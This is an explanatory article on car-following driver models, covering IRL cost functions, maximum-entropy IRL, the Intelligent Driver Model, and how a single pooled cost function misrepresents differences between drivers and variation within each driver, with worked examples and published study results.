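# Driver models with one average cost function, and stochastic models of how drivers differ

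## What is a driver model with a learned cost function?

A driver model is a mathematical description of how a person drives that a computer can run. It takes the current traffic situation as input and predicts what the driver will do next. Engineers use driver models to simulate traffic, to adapt cruise control to the owner's habits, and to help automated cars anticipate what the people around them will do. Much of the research deals with car-following, where a driver follows another car in the same lane and controls only the speed.

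Many driver models treat the driver as trying to keep a cost low. A cost function is a formula that scores a trajectory (the car's path and speed over time), with lower scores for trajectories the driver prefers. Some papers use a reward function instead, which is a cost function with the sign reversed. Drivers cannot state their cost function, so researchers infer it from recordings of their driving, called demonstrations, on the assumption that the driver was at least roughly minimising it. This inference is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

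### A cost for following another car

Ozkan and Ma (2021), in *Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control and Impacts on Mixed Traffic*, built a typical car-following cost. It has four features, a feature being a measured property of the trajectory. Each one adds up a squared quantity over three seconds of driving: the acceleration, the shortfall from a desired speed $v_d$, the speed difference to the vehicle ahead (which drives at $v_p$), and the deviation of the gap $d$ from a desired gap $d^*$. Each feature has a weight, a number that sets how much it counts:

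$$J = w_1\!\int\! \dot v^2\,dt + w_2\!\int\! (v_d - v)^2\,dt + w_3\!\int\! (v_p - v)^2\,dt + w_4\!\int\! (d - d^*)^2\,dt, \qquad d^* = \tau v + 5\ \text{m}.$$

Here $v$ is the car's own speed and $\tau$ is a time headway, the time the car needs to cover the gap at its present speed. The features conflict, and the weights determine the trade-off between them. For example, a driver who has fallen too far back can only close the gap by accelerating and going faster than the leader for a while, both of which increase the cost.

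Ozkan and Ma fitted the weights separately to two real drivers, using three recorded trips from each and keeping a fourth for testing:

| Feature | Driver 1 | Driver 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 0.989 | 0.970 |
| Desired speed | 0.064 | 0.055 |
| Relative speed | 0.962 | 0.867 |
| Gap | 0.112 | 0.132 |

Suppose driver 1 is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m behind a leader at the same speed, with a headway of 1 s (so a desired gap of 25 m) and a desired speed of 22 m/s. Holding that speed for three seconds has a cost of 9.2, nearly all of it because the gap is too long. Accelerating at 1 m/s² shortens the gap but has a cost of 14.8, mostly because the two cars' speeds then differ. The constant acceleration with the lowest cost, 7.3, is 0.33 m/s². With driver 2's weights in the same situation, it would be 0.39 m/s².

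Although that difference is small, driver 2's model followed at a much shorter gap than driver 1's in Ozkan and Ma's traffic simulation. The likely reason is that the drivers' cost functions also differ in the headway $\tau$, which is part of a feature. Ozkan and Ma set $\tau$ beforehand to the shortest headway in each driver's recordings, rather than learning it along with the weights.

The weights in the table also can't be compared down a column, because squared distances and squared accelerations have different units. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (Morales and Ferreri, 2026) avoids this problem by first dividing each feature by a typical scale, so that equal weights mean equal influence. The study used small one-person vehicles for pedestrian paths, which pairs of people drove side by side along an office corridor while chatting,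 but researchers use the same method for cars.

### Learning the weights from recordings

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, when inferring weights from behaviour, many different sets of weights explain the same trips. Setting every weight to zero, for example, explains any trip, because every trajectory is then equally good. Real drivers are also imperfect, so there may be no sensible weights that make their recorded trajectory the best one.

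Maximum-entropy IRL deals with both problems by giving up the idea that the driver always takes the cheapest trajectory. It assumes that a trajectory $\xi$ becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises:

$$P(\xi \mid w) = \frac{e^{-w\cdot f(\xi)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \int e^{-w\cdot f(\xi')}\,d\xi'.$$

The cost $w\cdot f(\xi)$ is the weighted sum of the trajectory's features. The normalising term $Z$ sums the numerator over every trajectory the driver could have taken, so that the probabilities add up to one. The name comes from the statistical principle of maximum entropy. Of all the distributions whose average features match the recorded ones, this one has the highest entropy, meaning it builds in no preference beyond what the features require.

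If driver 1 in the example had only the three options above, the probability would be 87% for the gentle acceleration, 13% for holding speed, and less than 0.1% for the hard acceleration. Doubling all four weights would keep the same ranking but change the split between the first two options to 98 to 2. The ratios between the weights therefore describe what the driver prefers, and their overall size describes how reliably the driver acts on those preferences. Morales and Ferreri accordingly interpret larger weights as describing a more deterministic driver. In *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020) represent this reliability by multiplying the cost by a separate number, which they call the driver's rationality.

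Fitting means finding the weights that make the demonstrations as probable as possible. Differentiating the logarithm of the formula gives a simple rule for each weight:

$$w_k \leftarrow w_k + \eta\left(\mathbb{E}[f_k] - \tilde f_k\right).$$

Here $\tilde f_k$ is the average value of feature $k$ in the recordings, $\mathbb{E}[f_k]$ is the average that the model predicts with its current weights, and $\eta$ is a step size. If the model's trajectories accelerate harder than the driver did, the weight on acceleration goes up. This penalizes hard acceleration more, so the next predicted trajectories accelerate more gently. The process stops when the predicted and observed averages match.

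Ziebart and colleagues learned a cost function for route choice from more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 features, such as road type and number of turns, and fitted one set of weights to all the drivers together. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the taxi took, compared with 72% for the fastest route.

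A road network has a finite number of segments, so the predicted average $\mathbb{E}[f_k]$ can be computed. But steering and acceleration vary continuously, so researchers can't sum over every possible trajectory and have to approximate the average. In *Modeling Human Driving Behavior in Highway Scenario using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Lv and Wu (2020) generate a limited set of smooth candidate trajectories with different target speeds and lanes, and take the average over these, weighted by their probability.

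Ozkan and Ma simplify the calculation by replacing the average with a single trajectory, the one with the lowest cost. They start with every weight at 1 and cut the recordings into three-second segments. For each segment, they compute the lowest-cost smooth curve that starts from the driver's actual position, speed and acceleration. Then they compare the curve's features with the driver's, adjust the weights, and repeat. The resulting models predicted speed on the test trips with a root-mean-square error of 0.72 m/s for driver 1 and 0.45 m/s for driver 2.

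Fitting with this shortcut can recover the ratios between weights but not how closely the driver sticks to the optimum, because doubling all the weights does not change which trajectory has the lowest cost.

### From weights to a trajectory

To make the fitted model drive, Ozkan and Ma run an optimisation every second. Each time, the program finds the accelerations for the next three seconds, one per second, that give the lowest total cost while keeping the gap above 5 m. It applies only the first of them, then optimises again one second later from the new situation. Engineers call this model predictive control. It needs a forecast of the leader's speed, and Ozkan and Ma assume a perfect one for those three seconds, which the car ahead would send by radio.

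Sun and colleagues generate their predictions with the same loop. Morales and Ferreri choose from a ready-made set of candidate trajectories at each step, but also execute only the first command before choosing again. They also had to change several weights after fitting. Their fit ranks candidates at single instants, so it could not account for faults that build up over a run, such as a vehicle spinning in place.

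A model of this kind is deterministic, so it produces the same trajectory each time it starts in the same position behind the same leader. Maximum-entropy IRL does not require this. Even with one fixed set of weights, its formula defines a probability distribution over trajectories, and the modeller decides at the last step how to select one. Huang, Lv and Wu give every candidate a probability and then execute the most probable one. The planner in *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022), by Huang, Liu and colleagues, can either take the most probable candidate or draw one at random according to the probabilities.

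Keeping only the lowest-cost trajectory is common. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Learning* (Ozkan, Rocque and Ma, 2021) describes most IRL driver models as deterministic, with a single cost function that represents average behaviour.

Some of the literature confuses randomness in how drivers behave with randomness in what they prefer. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, introduces maximum-entropy IRL as a search for a distribution over reward functions, but its equations contain one weight vector and a distribution over trajectories. A distribution over trajectories with one set of weights describes a driver who has fixed preferences and carries them out inexactly, whereas several sets of weights describe drivers with different preferences, or one driver whose preferences vary over time.

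### The Intelligent Driver Model

The other main way to describe a driver skips the optimisation and gives the acceleration directly. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, published the best-known formula of this type in 2000, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM):

$$\dot v = a\,\big[\,1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (s^*/s)^2\,\big], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

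The car's speed is $v$, the gap is $s$, and $\Delta v$ is the speed at which the car is closing on its leader. The first two terms in the bracket make the car accelerate until it reaches the desired speed $v_0$. The last term makes it brake as the gap shrinks towards the desired gap $s^*$. The desired gap is the sum of a standstill distance $s_0$, a distance that grows with speed at a rate set by the desired time headway $T$, and an extra margin for when the car is closing fast. The remaining parameters are the maximum acceleration $a$, the comfortable braking rate $b$ and the exponent $\delta$, which modellers usually leave at 4.

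*Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model* (Zhang and Sun, 2022) lists recommended values for the other five: 33.3 m/s for $v_0$, 2 m for $s_0$, 1.6 s for $T$, and 1.5 and 1.67 m/s² for $a$ and $b$. In the earlier situation, a driver with these values is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m behind a leader at the same speed. The desired gap is 34 m, so the car brakes at about 0.6 m/s². If the desired headway were 1 s instead of 1.6 s, the same car would accelerate at 0.5 m/s².

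The headway $T$ thus acts much like a preference, and one driver's $T$ can naturally be called more cautious than another's. But it is a target in seconds rather than a cost weight. An observer can check it against actual driving, and it involves no trade-off with comfort or speed. Its closest counterpart in Ozkan and Ma's cost is $\tau$, the headway inside the gap feature.

The IDM is widely used in traffic research. In *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) count 3,458 citations of the original paper, the most for any classic car-following model, and note that the traffic simulator SUMO includes the model. They list its deterministic form and its difficulty in representing differences between drivers among the model's limitations. In the original paper, Treiber and colleagues simulated identical vehicles, but noted that matching the data more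 closely would require different types of driver and vehicle, or an extra term in the desired gap.

A model can also combine the two approaches. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each driver a cost function with a term that penalises only gaps shorter than the IDM's desired gap. The paper estimates ten numbers for each of 819 vehicles in Washington, D.C.: eight weights, a desired speed and a delay in perceiving other vehicles.

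### Three kinds of variation

People do not all drive alike, and there are three different ways in which two recordings of the same situation can come out different.

Between-driver variation is a lasting difference from one person to another. For example, one commuter stays two seconds behind the car ahead on the motorway every morning, while her neighbour stays one second behind on the same road. Part of this difference may come from the car, and Zhang and Sun state that by "driver behavior" they mean the driver and the vehicle together.

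Within-driver variation is a change in how the same person drives in similar situations. For example, a commuter might keep a two-second gap to the car ahead on a quiet Sunday, but a gap of one and a half seconds when she is late for work. Papers define this variation differently. *A Driving Regime-Embedded Deep Learning Framework for Modeling Intra-Driver Heterogeneity* (2025) includes how a driver's behavior varies across conditions, such as accelerating and cruising. *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (2026) includes only differences in how the same driver responds to the same stimulus. The narrower definition is more useful here because even a driver with fixed preferences behaves differently when the situation changes.

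Action noise is the variation in a driver's behaviour that remains when her preferences stay fixed. A commuter on a quiet Sunday may want a constant two-second gap, but her foot is not perfectly steady, so the gap drifts by a few metres. The simplest model of this noise is the probabilistic Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) that Zhang and Sun describe, which adds a random error to the IDM's acceleration at every time step and keeps its five parameters fixed.

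The three are easy to confuse in recordings. Morales and Ferreri's pairs switched every few seconds between riding close together on a diagonal (about 0.65 m apart sideways) and riding abreast (about 1.4 m). All ten pairs did both, spending between 38% and 60% of the time in the close formation, so the variation was within pairs. If the recordings were pooled, it could be mistaken for two types of pair or for unsteadiness. The fitted planner, whose cost function allows only one preferred separation, held about 1.16 m, a distance between the two that people chose.

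## What does one cost function capture when drivers differ?

Given the mathematics of maximum-entropy IRL, we should expect a compromise like the planner's 1.16 m when a single set of weights has to cover several ways of driving. A pooled model fits the same weights to all the drivers' recordings. Researchers often have little choice but to pool. Sun and colleagues point out that most vehicle datasets come from public roads, where the cameras record many people with different preferences and nobody labels those preferences.

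### What a pooled fit matches

Suppose the data consist of $N$ recorded trajectories, $\xi_1$ to $\xi_N$. The pooled fit chooses the weights that maximise the logarithm of their joint probability:

$$L(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[-w\cdot f(\xi_i) - \log Z_i(w)\right].$$

Here $Z_i$ is the normalising term for situation $i$. Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives the matching condition from the previous section, with the averages now taken over everyone's recordings:

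$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_i[f_k \mid \hat w] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_k(\xi_i).$$

The left side is the model's average for the feature and the right side is the dataset's. A pooled model therefore reproduces the average of every feature in its cost function, such as the average squared acceleration. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the result is the same whether one starts from the likelihood, as here, or looks for the highest-entropy behaviour that has these averages. (Many studies also add a small penalty on large weights, which makes the match slightly inexact.)

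Nothing in the equation depends on who drove. If someone swapped the names on the recordings, the fitted weights would stay the same.

Matching the averages is much weaker than matching the behaviour. Take two equally common drivers who each follow the maximum-entropy formula, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ on a single feature. Together they produce the mixture

$$P_{\text{mix}}(\xi) = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{e^{-w_1 f(\xi)}}{Z(w_1)} + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{e^{-w_2 f(\xi)}}{Z(w_2)}.$$

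With one weight, the logarithm of a trajectory's probability plotted against the feature is a straight line. For the mixture it is a curve, because the driver with the larger weight produces most of the trajectories with low feature values, and the other driver produces most of those with high values. A straight line can meet this curve in at most two places. So if the drivers have only two options, one weight can reproduce how often they take each. With three or more values of the feature, no single weight can reproduce the mixture unless $w_1$ and $w_2$ are equal.

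### A merge with two kinds of driver

A single weight can reproduce the overall split between drivers' choices and still give the wrong probabilities for every driver. Sun and colleagues describe a highway merge where a conservative driver lets the car on the main road pass and an aggressive driver goes first. Suppose that half the drivers are aggressive and go first with probability 0.88, and the other half are conservative and go first with probability 0.12.

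The log-odds of going first are the natural logarithm of the probability of going first divided by the probability of giving way. In maximum-entropy IRL, they equal the cost of giving way minus the cost of going first. The probabilities above give log-odds of about +2 for the bold drivers and −2 for the cautious ones.

The merging car goes first in half of the recordings, so the pooled model predicts a probability of 0.5, or log-odds of 0. This correctly forecasts how many merging cars will go first, but it describes individual drivers badly, because it implies no preference and every driver in the population has one.

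The error shows up as soon as the same driver merges twice. Bold and cautious drivers each make the same choice both times with probability $0.88^2 + 0.12^2$, or 79%. The pooled model predicts 50% because it treats each driver's merges as independent, with even odds of going first. Over ten merges, about 45% of the drivers go first at least eight times, while the pooled model predicts 5%.

A single weight fitted to all the drivers' choices differs from the average of their individual weights. Suppose giving way means waiting five seconds. Half of the drivers hate waiting and have log-odds of 4 for going first, and the other half don't mind and have log-odds of 0. The first group goes first 98% of the time and the second 50%, which makes 74% overall. The pooled fit therefore gives log-odds of 1.05, which correspond to 74%. The average of the two groups' log-odds is 2, which would correspond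 to 88%.

When drivers all lean in the same direction but to different degrees, pooling their choices makes the preference look weaker than their average preference, because the probability of a choice levels off near 100% as the preference for it grows. A driver who already goes first 98% of the time can hardly go first more often, however much she hates waiting, so strong preferences raise the average probability less than their size would suggest.

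How much weaker depends on the situations in the data. If giving way delayed drivers by ten seconds instead of five, each driver's log-odds would double, to 8 and 0, and 75% of drivers would go first. The log-odds in the pooled model from the five-second merges would also double, to 2.1, so it would predict 89%. The model matches the overall split exactly for the five-second delay, but its prediction for the ten-second delay is 14 percentage points too high, even though no driver's preferences have changed.

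### A headway that nobody keeps

When drivers choose along a continuous scale, the pooled model can also predict behaviour that almost nobody shows. Suppose half of the drivers aim for a time headway of 0.8 s and half for 2.0 s, and each driver's actual headway $h$ varies around the target $h^*$ with a standard deviation of 0.2 s. A cost of $w(h-h^*)^2$ describes each driver perfectly. Under the maximum-entropy formula, it produces a bell curve centred on $h^*$ with a variance of $1/(2w)$, so each driver has a weight $w$ of 12.5.

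A pooled fit that learns both $w$ and $h^*$ has to match the average headway and the average squared headway. The fitted target is 1.4 s. The table compares the drivers with two ways of using the pooled model, sampling from the fitted bell curve and always picking the headway with the lowest cost.

| | Real mixture | Pooled model, sampled | Pooled model, lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average headway | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
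| Headways between 1.2 and 1.6 s | 2% | 25% | 100% |
| Headways below 0.4 s | 1% | 6% | 0% |

All three have the right average, but the model assigns the lowest cost to the range that drivers nearly always avoid. Sampling from the model produces about five times too many dangerously short headways, while picking the lowest cost produces none. An engineer using the model to estimate how often cars follow too closely would therefore overestimate it by sampling and underestimate it by picking the lowest cost.

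### How differences between drivers become noise

The sampled version has too many extreme headways because the pooled model makes every driver less precise. Each driver's own variation contributes a variance of 0.04 s², and the difference between the two targets contributes another 0.36 s². The pooled model has one target, so it can produce the total of 0.40 s² only by lowering the fitted weight from 12.5 to 1.25.

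Smaller weights mean a less reliable driver, so the pooled model describes drivers who are a tenth as strict about their headway as the real ones. It treats variation between drivers as action noise. A hierarchical model can distinguish the two because it gives each driver separate parameters.

Economists use a closely related model of choice. Rawat and Rust note that people in the same observed situation typically make different choices, which a model with a single best action cannot explain. Economists therefore add a random term for whatever the person knows and the researcher does not. With the usual distribution for that term, the model gives the same formula as maximum-entropy IRL. The standard version also assumes that the random terms are independent from one decision to the next, which Rawat and Rust call restrictive and attribute to the need to keep the computation manageable. A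 driver's character violates this assumption because it persists across decisions, yet if boldness is part of the random term, the model draws it anew at every merge.

Leaving other causes out of the model can have a similar effect. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated a driver with limited attention on a road with cones and parked cars, then used IRL to look for a reward function that would explain the driving without the attention limit. The paper reports that the best reward function it found produced much noisier driving than the original, and that the simulated driver sometimes failed to reach the goal. The simulation didn't include differences between drivers, so it is only a parallel, but in both cases behavior appears random in the model because the cost function cannot express its cause.

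### Who makes the averaging claim, and is the average arbitrary?

Papers that propose alternatives to a single cost function often claim that it describes an average driver. Sun and colleagues wrote in 2020 that traditional IRL learns a single cost function to represent "the average behavior". In 2021, Ozkan and colleagues argued that one cost function is not enough even for a single person, and criticised Sun and colleagues' model for giving each driver only one.

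More recent versions of this argument differ in what they say is averaged. Wang, Kong and colleagues (2025) write in *HAD-Gen*, which describes a system for generating test scenarios for automated cars, that IRL tends to learn "an average driving policy" and so may lose diversity. Zhang, Wu and Sun (2025), in *Markov Regime-Switching Intelligent Driver Model for Interpretable Car-Following Behavior*, make the argument about the IDM, which has no learned cost function. A driver who comes up behind a slower car might brake gently, hold her speed for a moment or accelerate to change lanes. If a modeller fits one acceleration to all of these by minimising the squared error, the result is pulled toward their mean and loses the sharp transitions of real driving. This method averages actions, whereas maximum-entropy IRL matches averages of features.

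In a master's thesis at Delft, *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, Koev (2026) writes that the reward function learned from a mix of drivers typically collapses into "an arbitrary average" or disproportionately favours one kind of driver.

In maximum-entropy IRL, the log-likelihood $L(w)$ has no separate local peaks, so the data completely determine the matched averages, and two researchers with the same recordings and features will get the same predictions. The average is therefore not arbitrary, but it does depend on which drivers are in the data. Each recording counts equally, so a driver with more trips has more influence. If three quarters of the recordings in the headway example came from the drivers who keep 0.8 s, the fitted target would be 1.1 s instead of 1.4 s. The weights also depend on which situations the recordings contain, as the ten-second merge showed.

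Koev's second possibility, that one kind of driver wins, can easily arise when drivers choose between two options. If 60% of the merging drivers were bold, the pooled model would give going first a probability of 58%. A planner that always takes the most probable option would then go first every time. With a continuous quantity such as headway, the same rule picks the value in the middle.

Koev's own experiments fit this explanation better than they fit an arbitrary average. They use IQ-Learn, which learns the value of each action directly and computes the reward from that, so the feature-matching result does not carry over to it. The training data were equal parts of three simulated types of driver: egoistic, prosocial and altruistic. In a small grid world, the learned driver stopped before the intersection and never crossed, whether or not there was traffic. In a more realistic intersection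 simulator, it behaved as follows:

| | Egoistic | Prosocial | Altruistic | Mean of the three | Learned from the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (km/h) | 28 | 16 | 5.8 | 16.6 | 10.2 |
| Time stopped | 2% | 33% | 62% | 32% | 51.5% |

The learned driver is clearly more cautious than the average of the drivers it was learned from. The thesis describes it in one place as settling on one of the driver types at random, and in another as reliably defaulting to caution. The second description matches the results, since the learned driver was cautious in all three test environments. Koev attributes the grid-world result to the prosocial and altruistic drivers both yielding often, which would make caution the majority behaviour.

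Simulated drivers have known preferences, so they are also useful for measuring how much accuracy is lost when one cost function is fitted to all of them. Sun and colleagues simulated 2,000 trajectories of a point moving towards a reference state, with each trajectory's trade-off between accuracy and effort drawn from one of two distinct groups. The average error on test trajectories was 5.6 cm with a single cost function, 1.0 cm with two, and 0.3 cm with one learned for every training trajectory. However, the models with several cost functions used features of the test trajectory to choose among them, which a model with only one does not need to do. The improvement therefore reflects both having the right cost function and identifying when it applies.

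### The case for one cost function

A pooled model can still be a good choice, mainly because it needs less data from each driver. To predict one driver's typical headway, a modeller could use the population average, which will be off by however much that driver differs from it. The modeller could instead average a few recordings of that driver, but such a small sample is noisy.

In the headway example, the second option is better after one recording, because the drivers differ from the average by 0.6 s and vary by only 0.2 s. If drivers' typical headways instead had a standard deviation of only 0.1 s, and each driver's headway varied by 0.4 s from one recording to the next, a driver's own average would be the better predictor only after more than 16 independent recordings.

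A dataset may contain very little data on each driver. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) learned seven weights per driver from a recording of a Los Angeles freeway, in which each car is visible for only 50 to 70 seconds. The study cut each car's track into 50 five-second clips and trained on 35 of them. Fifty such clips fit into about a minute only if they overlap heavily, so they hold far less independent information than 50 separate clips would. A pooled model can learn from all of the nearly 3,000 vehicles in the same dataset.

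One cost function may also be enough when the goal is to predict or serve people in the aggregate. A traffic engineer who wants to know how many cars will go first at a merge gets the right answer from the pooled model, as long as the merge resembles the ones in the data. Rawat and Rust describe a larger example, in which a team working on Google Maps used 110 million trips to learn what travellers look for in a route and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. They also cite a 2024 study by Zhuang and colleagues in which learned driving rewards generalised across drivers.

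Morales and Ferreri tested this kind of generalisation by fitting their weights without one pair of drivers and then predicting that pair. They ranked the drivers' actual choice among all the candidate trajectories, on a scale where 1 is the top and 0.5 is chance. The average rank was 0.898, and even the least predictable of the ten pairs reached 0.848. The model gave the actual choice a geometric mean probability of 3.5%, almost exactly the same as when the pair was included in the fit. Picking at random would give 0.8%.

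This is good evidence that people share much of what matters in this task, though the result is partly due to the choice of features, since setting all the weights equal already gives 2.3%. A high ranking also doesn't rule out the problems described above, as this planner's compromise separation shows.

Tailoring predictions to individual drivers can bring only small gains, even with plenty of data. *DriveDNA* (2026), a large dataset of everyday driving, tested how well a neural network predicted drivers' acceleration and steering patterns with and without information about who was driving. Adding the driver information brought the predicted distributions closer to the real ones by 2% on one measure and 3% on another, and made no consistent difference on a third. It mostly changed the predicted distribution for some of the drivers and left the average prediction about the same.

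That result is weaker evidence for pooling than it looks, because measures that compare distributions across many drivers can miss errors like the one in the merge example, where the model predicted the overall split perfectly but was wrong about each driver.

Finally, some apparent differences between drivers are differences between their situations, and a better feature can account for them without changing the weights. Ozkan and Ma's desired gap of $\tau v + 5$ m is an example. With $\tau = 1$ s, two drivers with identical preferences would keep 10 m at 5 m/s in a traffic jam and 30 m at 25 m/s on an open road, which are time headways of 2.0 s and 1.2 s. A modeller who compared only the headways would conclude that the first driver was much more cautious, but a single cost function with this desired gap describes both drivers exactly.

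Zhang and colleagues' model has one hidden variable for what the driver is doing, such as accelerating aggressively or following steadily, and another for the surrounding traffic, such as congestion or free flow. The parameters of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) depend on both. The model can therefore represent a driver who is usually relaxed but becomes aggressive in congestion. Someone comparing short recordings could easily mistake this driver for an aggressive person.

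Context can't explain every difference between drivers, though. The bold and cautious drivers in the merge example choose differently in the same situation, so no feature of the traffic would distinguish them. To tell whether differences in a dataset come from the situation or the driver, researchers need recordings of the same people in several situations and of different people in the same situation.

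## How much do drivers differ, and how much does each one vary?

The Shanghai Naturalistic Driving Study recorded the same people in many situations. Between December 2012 and December 2015, 60 licensed drivers drove 161,055 km on everyday trips in five cars with radar and cameras. *Modeling Car-Following Behavior on Urban Expressways in Shanghai* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) used these recordings to fit car-following models to individual drivers.

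### 42 drivers in Shanghai

Zhu and colleagues chose the 42 drivers who did nearly all of the car-following on urban expressways. For each driver, they randomly picked 50 periods of following the same vehicle for more than 15 seconds. The 2,100 periods total 863 minutes, an average of about 25 seconds each.

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) did best of the five models they tried. For each driver, they chose the parameters that brought the simulated gaps closest to the recorded ones, using 40 of the driver's periods for the fit and the other 10 for testing. They repeated this five times, testing on each period once. The average gap error was 19%, or about 4 m on a gap of 20 m. It was no higher on the test periods than on the periods used for the fit, so the parameters carried over to the driver's other trips.

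Then they simulated each driver with the parameters of the other 41 drivers. The average error rose to 31%, and the simulated car hit the car ahead five times, which never happened with the driver's own parameters.

The fitted desired headways had a mean of 0.88 s, with a 5th percentile of 0.36 s and a 95th percentile of 1.43 s. This fourfold range covers all five fits for each driver, 210 in total, so it includes any scatter among one person's fits as well as differences between drivers.

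Zhu and colleagues also measured each driver's average headway directly during steady following. The mean was 1.80 s, twice the fitted value, and the correlation between the measured and fitted headways was only 0.44. Much of the discrepancy comes from the IDM formula. At a constant speed behind a leader at the same speed, the model keeps a gap of

$$s_e = \frac{s_0 + vT}{\sqrt{1-(v/v_0)^{\delta}}},$$

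which is longer than $s_0 + vT$, especially when the exponent $\delta$ is small. Zhu and colleagues fitted $\delta$ instead of leaving it at the usual 4, and its median was 1.5. With the median value of every parameter, the model follows 41 m behind its leader at 80 km/h, a headway of 1.8 s, even though $T$ is only 0.95 s. A driver with a low fitted $T$ is therefore not necessarily a tailgater, because the desired speed and the exponent also affect the gap.

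### Trying one driver's parameters on another

Cross-comparison tests how well a model with one driver's parameters reproduces another driver's behavior. The errors form a square table with a row for each driver whose parameters the model uses and a column for each driver it tries to reproduce. The diagonal holds the errors for drivers modeled with their own parameters. If everyone drove alike, the other errors would be about as small as those on the diagonal, provided the diagonal errors come from held-out data.

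A swap exaggerates what a modeller would gain by replacing a pooled model with separate ones. Suppose that drivers' typical gaps differ from the population average with variance $B$, and that a model with the right parameters for a driver still has a mean squared error of $W$. Two randomly chosen drivers differ from each other by more than either differs from the average, so the expected squared errors are

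$$\text{own parameters: } W, \qquad \text{average parameters: } W + B, \qquad \text{another driver's parameters: } W + 2B.$$

In Shanghai, $W$ is about $0.19^2 = 0.036$ and $W + 2B$ is about $0.31^2 = 0.096$, so $B$ is about 0.030. An average driver's parameters would then give an error of about 26%. Separate parameters would reduce that to 19%, removing 45% of the squared error. This estimate is rough because it treats the average percentages as if they came from one simple model, but it shows the benefit of separate parameters more fairly than the 31% does.

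The diagonal also has to come from data that were not used for the fit. When it does not, its errors can be far below the others, as in *Simulating bicycle traffic by the Intelligent-Driver Model* (2018). Kurtc and Treiber fitted the IDM to cyclists riding around an 86 m oval, but their cameras covered only a 20 m straight. With five cyclists on the track, the average error was 1.7% with a rider's own parameters and 32% with another rider's.

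Kurtc and Treiber point out that the swapped errors mix differences between riders with the ordinary difficulty of predicting new data. The own-parameter error was low partly because it came from the same seconds of riding as the fit, and each recording was so short that the model could match it almost perfectly. The comparison therefore doesn't show that cyclists differ enormously. Separating the two effects would require fitting the model to one part of a rider's trajectory and testing it on another, but these trajectories were too short. The Shanghai study had enough data to test each driver on separate periods.

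### Three drivers in Stuttgart

An earlier cross-comparison is often cited as evidence that drivers' own inconsistency matters more than the differences between them. Kesting and Treiber (2008), in *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data*, used recordings of three people who drove the same radar-equipped car along a Stuttgart street in the afternoon rush hour, for 250, 400 and 300 seconds. These are the IDM's gap errors:

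| Parameters from | Tested on driver 1 | Tested on driver 2 | Tested on driver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | 20.7% | 35.2% | 41.1% |
| Driver 2 | 28.8% | 26.2% | 27.0% |
| Driver 3 | 28.7% | 40.1% | 13.0% |

Swapping the parameters clearly matters, and Kesting and Treiber attribute a significant part of the deviations to differences between drivers. But they also conclude that a large part of the calibration errors comes from variation within each driver's behavior, not from variation between drivers. The calibration errors are the ones on the diagonal, where each driver has separate parameters, so lasting differences between drivers cannot contribute to them.

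Later papers tend to leave out this context. *Offline Reconstruction of Missing Vehicle Trajectory Data from 3D LIDAR* (Sazara, Vatani Nezafat and Cetin, 2017) cites Kesting and Treiber's work for the claim that more of the calibration error comes from within drivers than from differences between them. The Stuttgart table gives no reason to think that differences between drivers are small, though a reader could easily take the claim that way. If we apply the Shanghai calculation to the table, separate parameters remove 46% of the squared error, almost the same share as in Shanghai. The close match is partly luck, since there are only three drivers and no held-out data.

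Kesting and Treiber's direct evidence for within-driver variation is also limited. Driver 3 stopped at three red lights and left gaps of 1.39, 1.42 and 1.64 m to the car in front. A model with one fixed standstill gap can't match all three, and Kesting and Treiber calculate that its error would be at least 7.9%. This covers only the standstills, which make up about 15% of the recording. If the model were perfect the rest of the time, its error over the whole recording would be about 3%, compared with the IDM's 18% on the same measure. The remainder could come from other changes in the driver's behaviour, but also from measurement noise or faults in the IDM, such as its lack of anticipation.

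### Splitting the variance

Other studies separate the variation between drivers from the variation within each driver. *Calibrating the Local and Platoon Dynamics of Car-following Models* (Kurtc and Treiber, 2016) did this with the NGSIM data, a widely used set of camera recordings of traffic on American roads. It used 15 minutes of afternoon traffic on about 500 m of Interstate 80 in California, in a version of the data that other researchers had reconstructed to remove measurement errors.

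First they fitted the IDM separately to each of 876 cars, which followed their real leaders in the simulation. Then they took 251 platoons of about five cars and gave every driver in a platoon the same parameters. They attributed all of the additional error to differences between drivers:

| Variance of the IDM's error | Gap (m²) | Speed (m²/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate parameters for each driver | 1.74 | 0.35 |
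| Shared parameters in each platoon | 12.01 | 0.57 |
| Difference, attributed to between-driver variation | 10.27 | 0.22 |
| Ratio of between-driver to within-driver variation | 5.9 | 0.6 |

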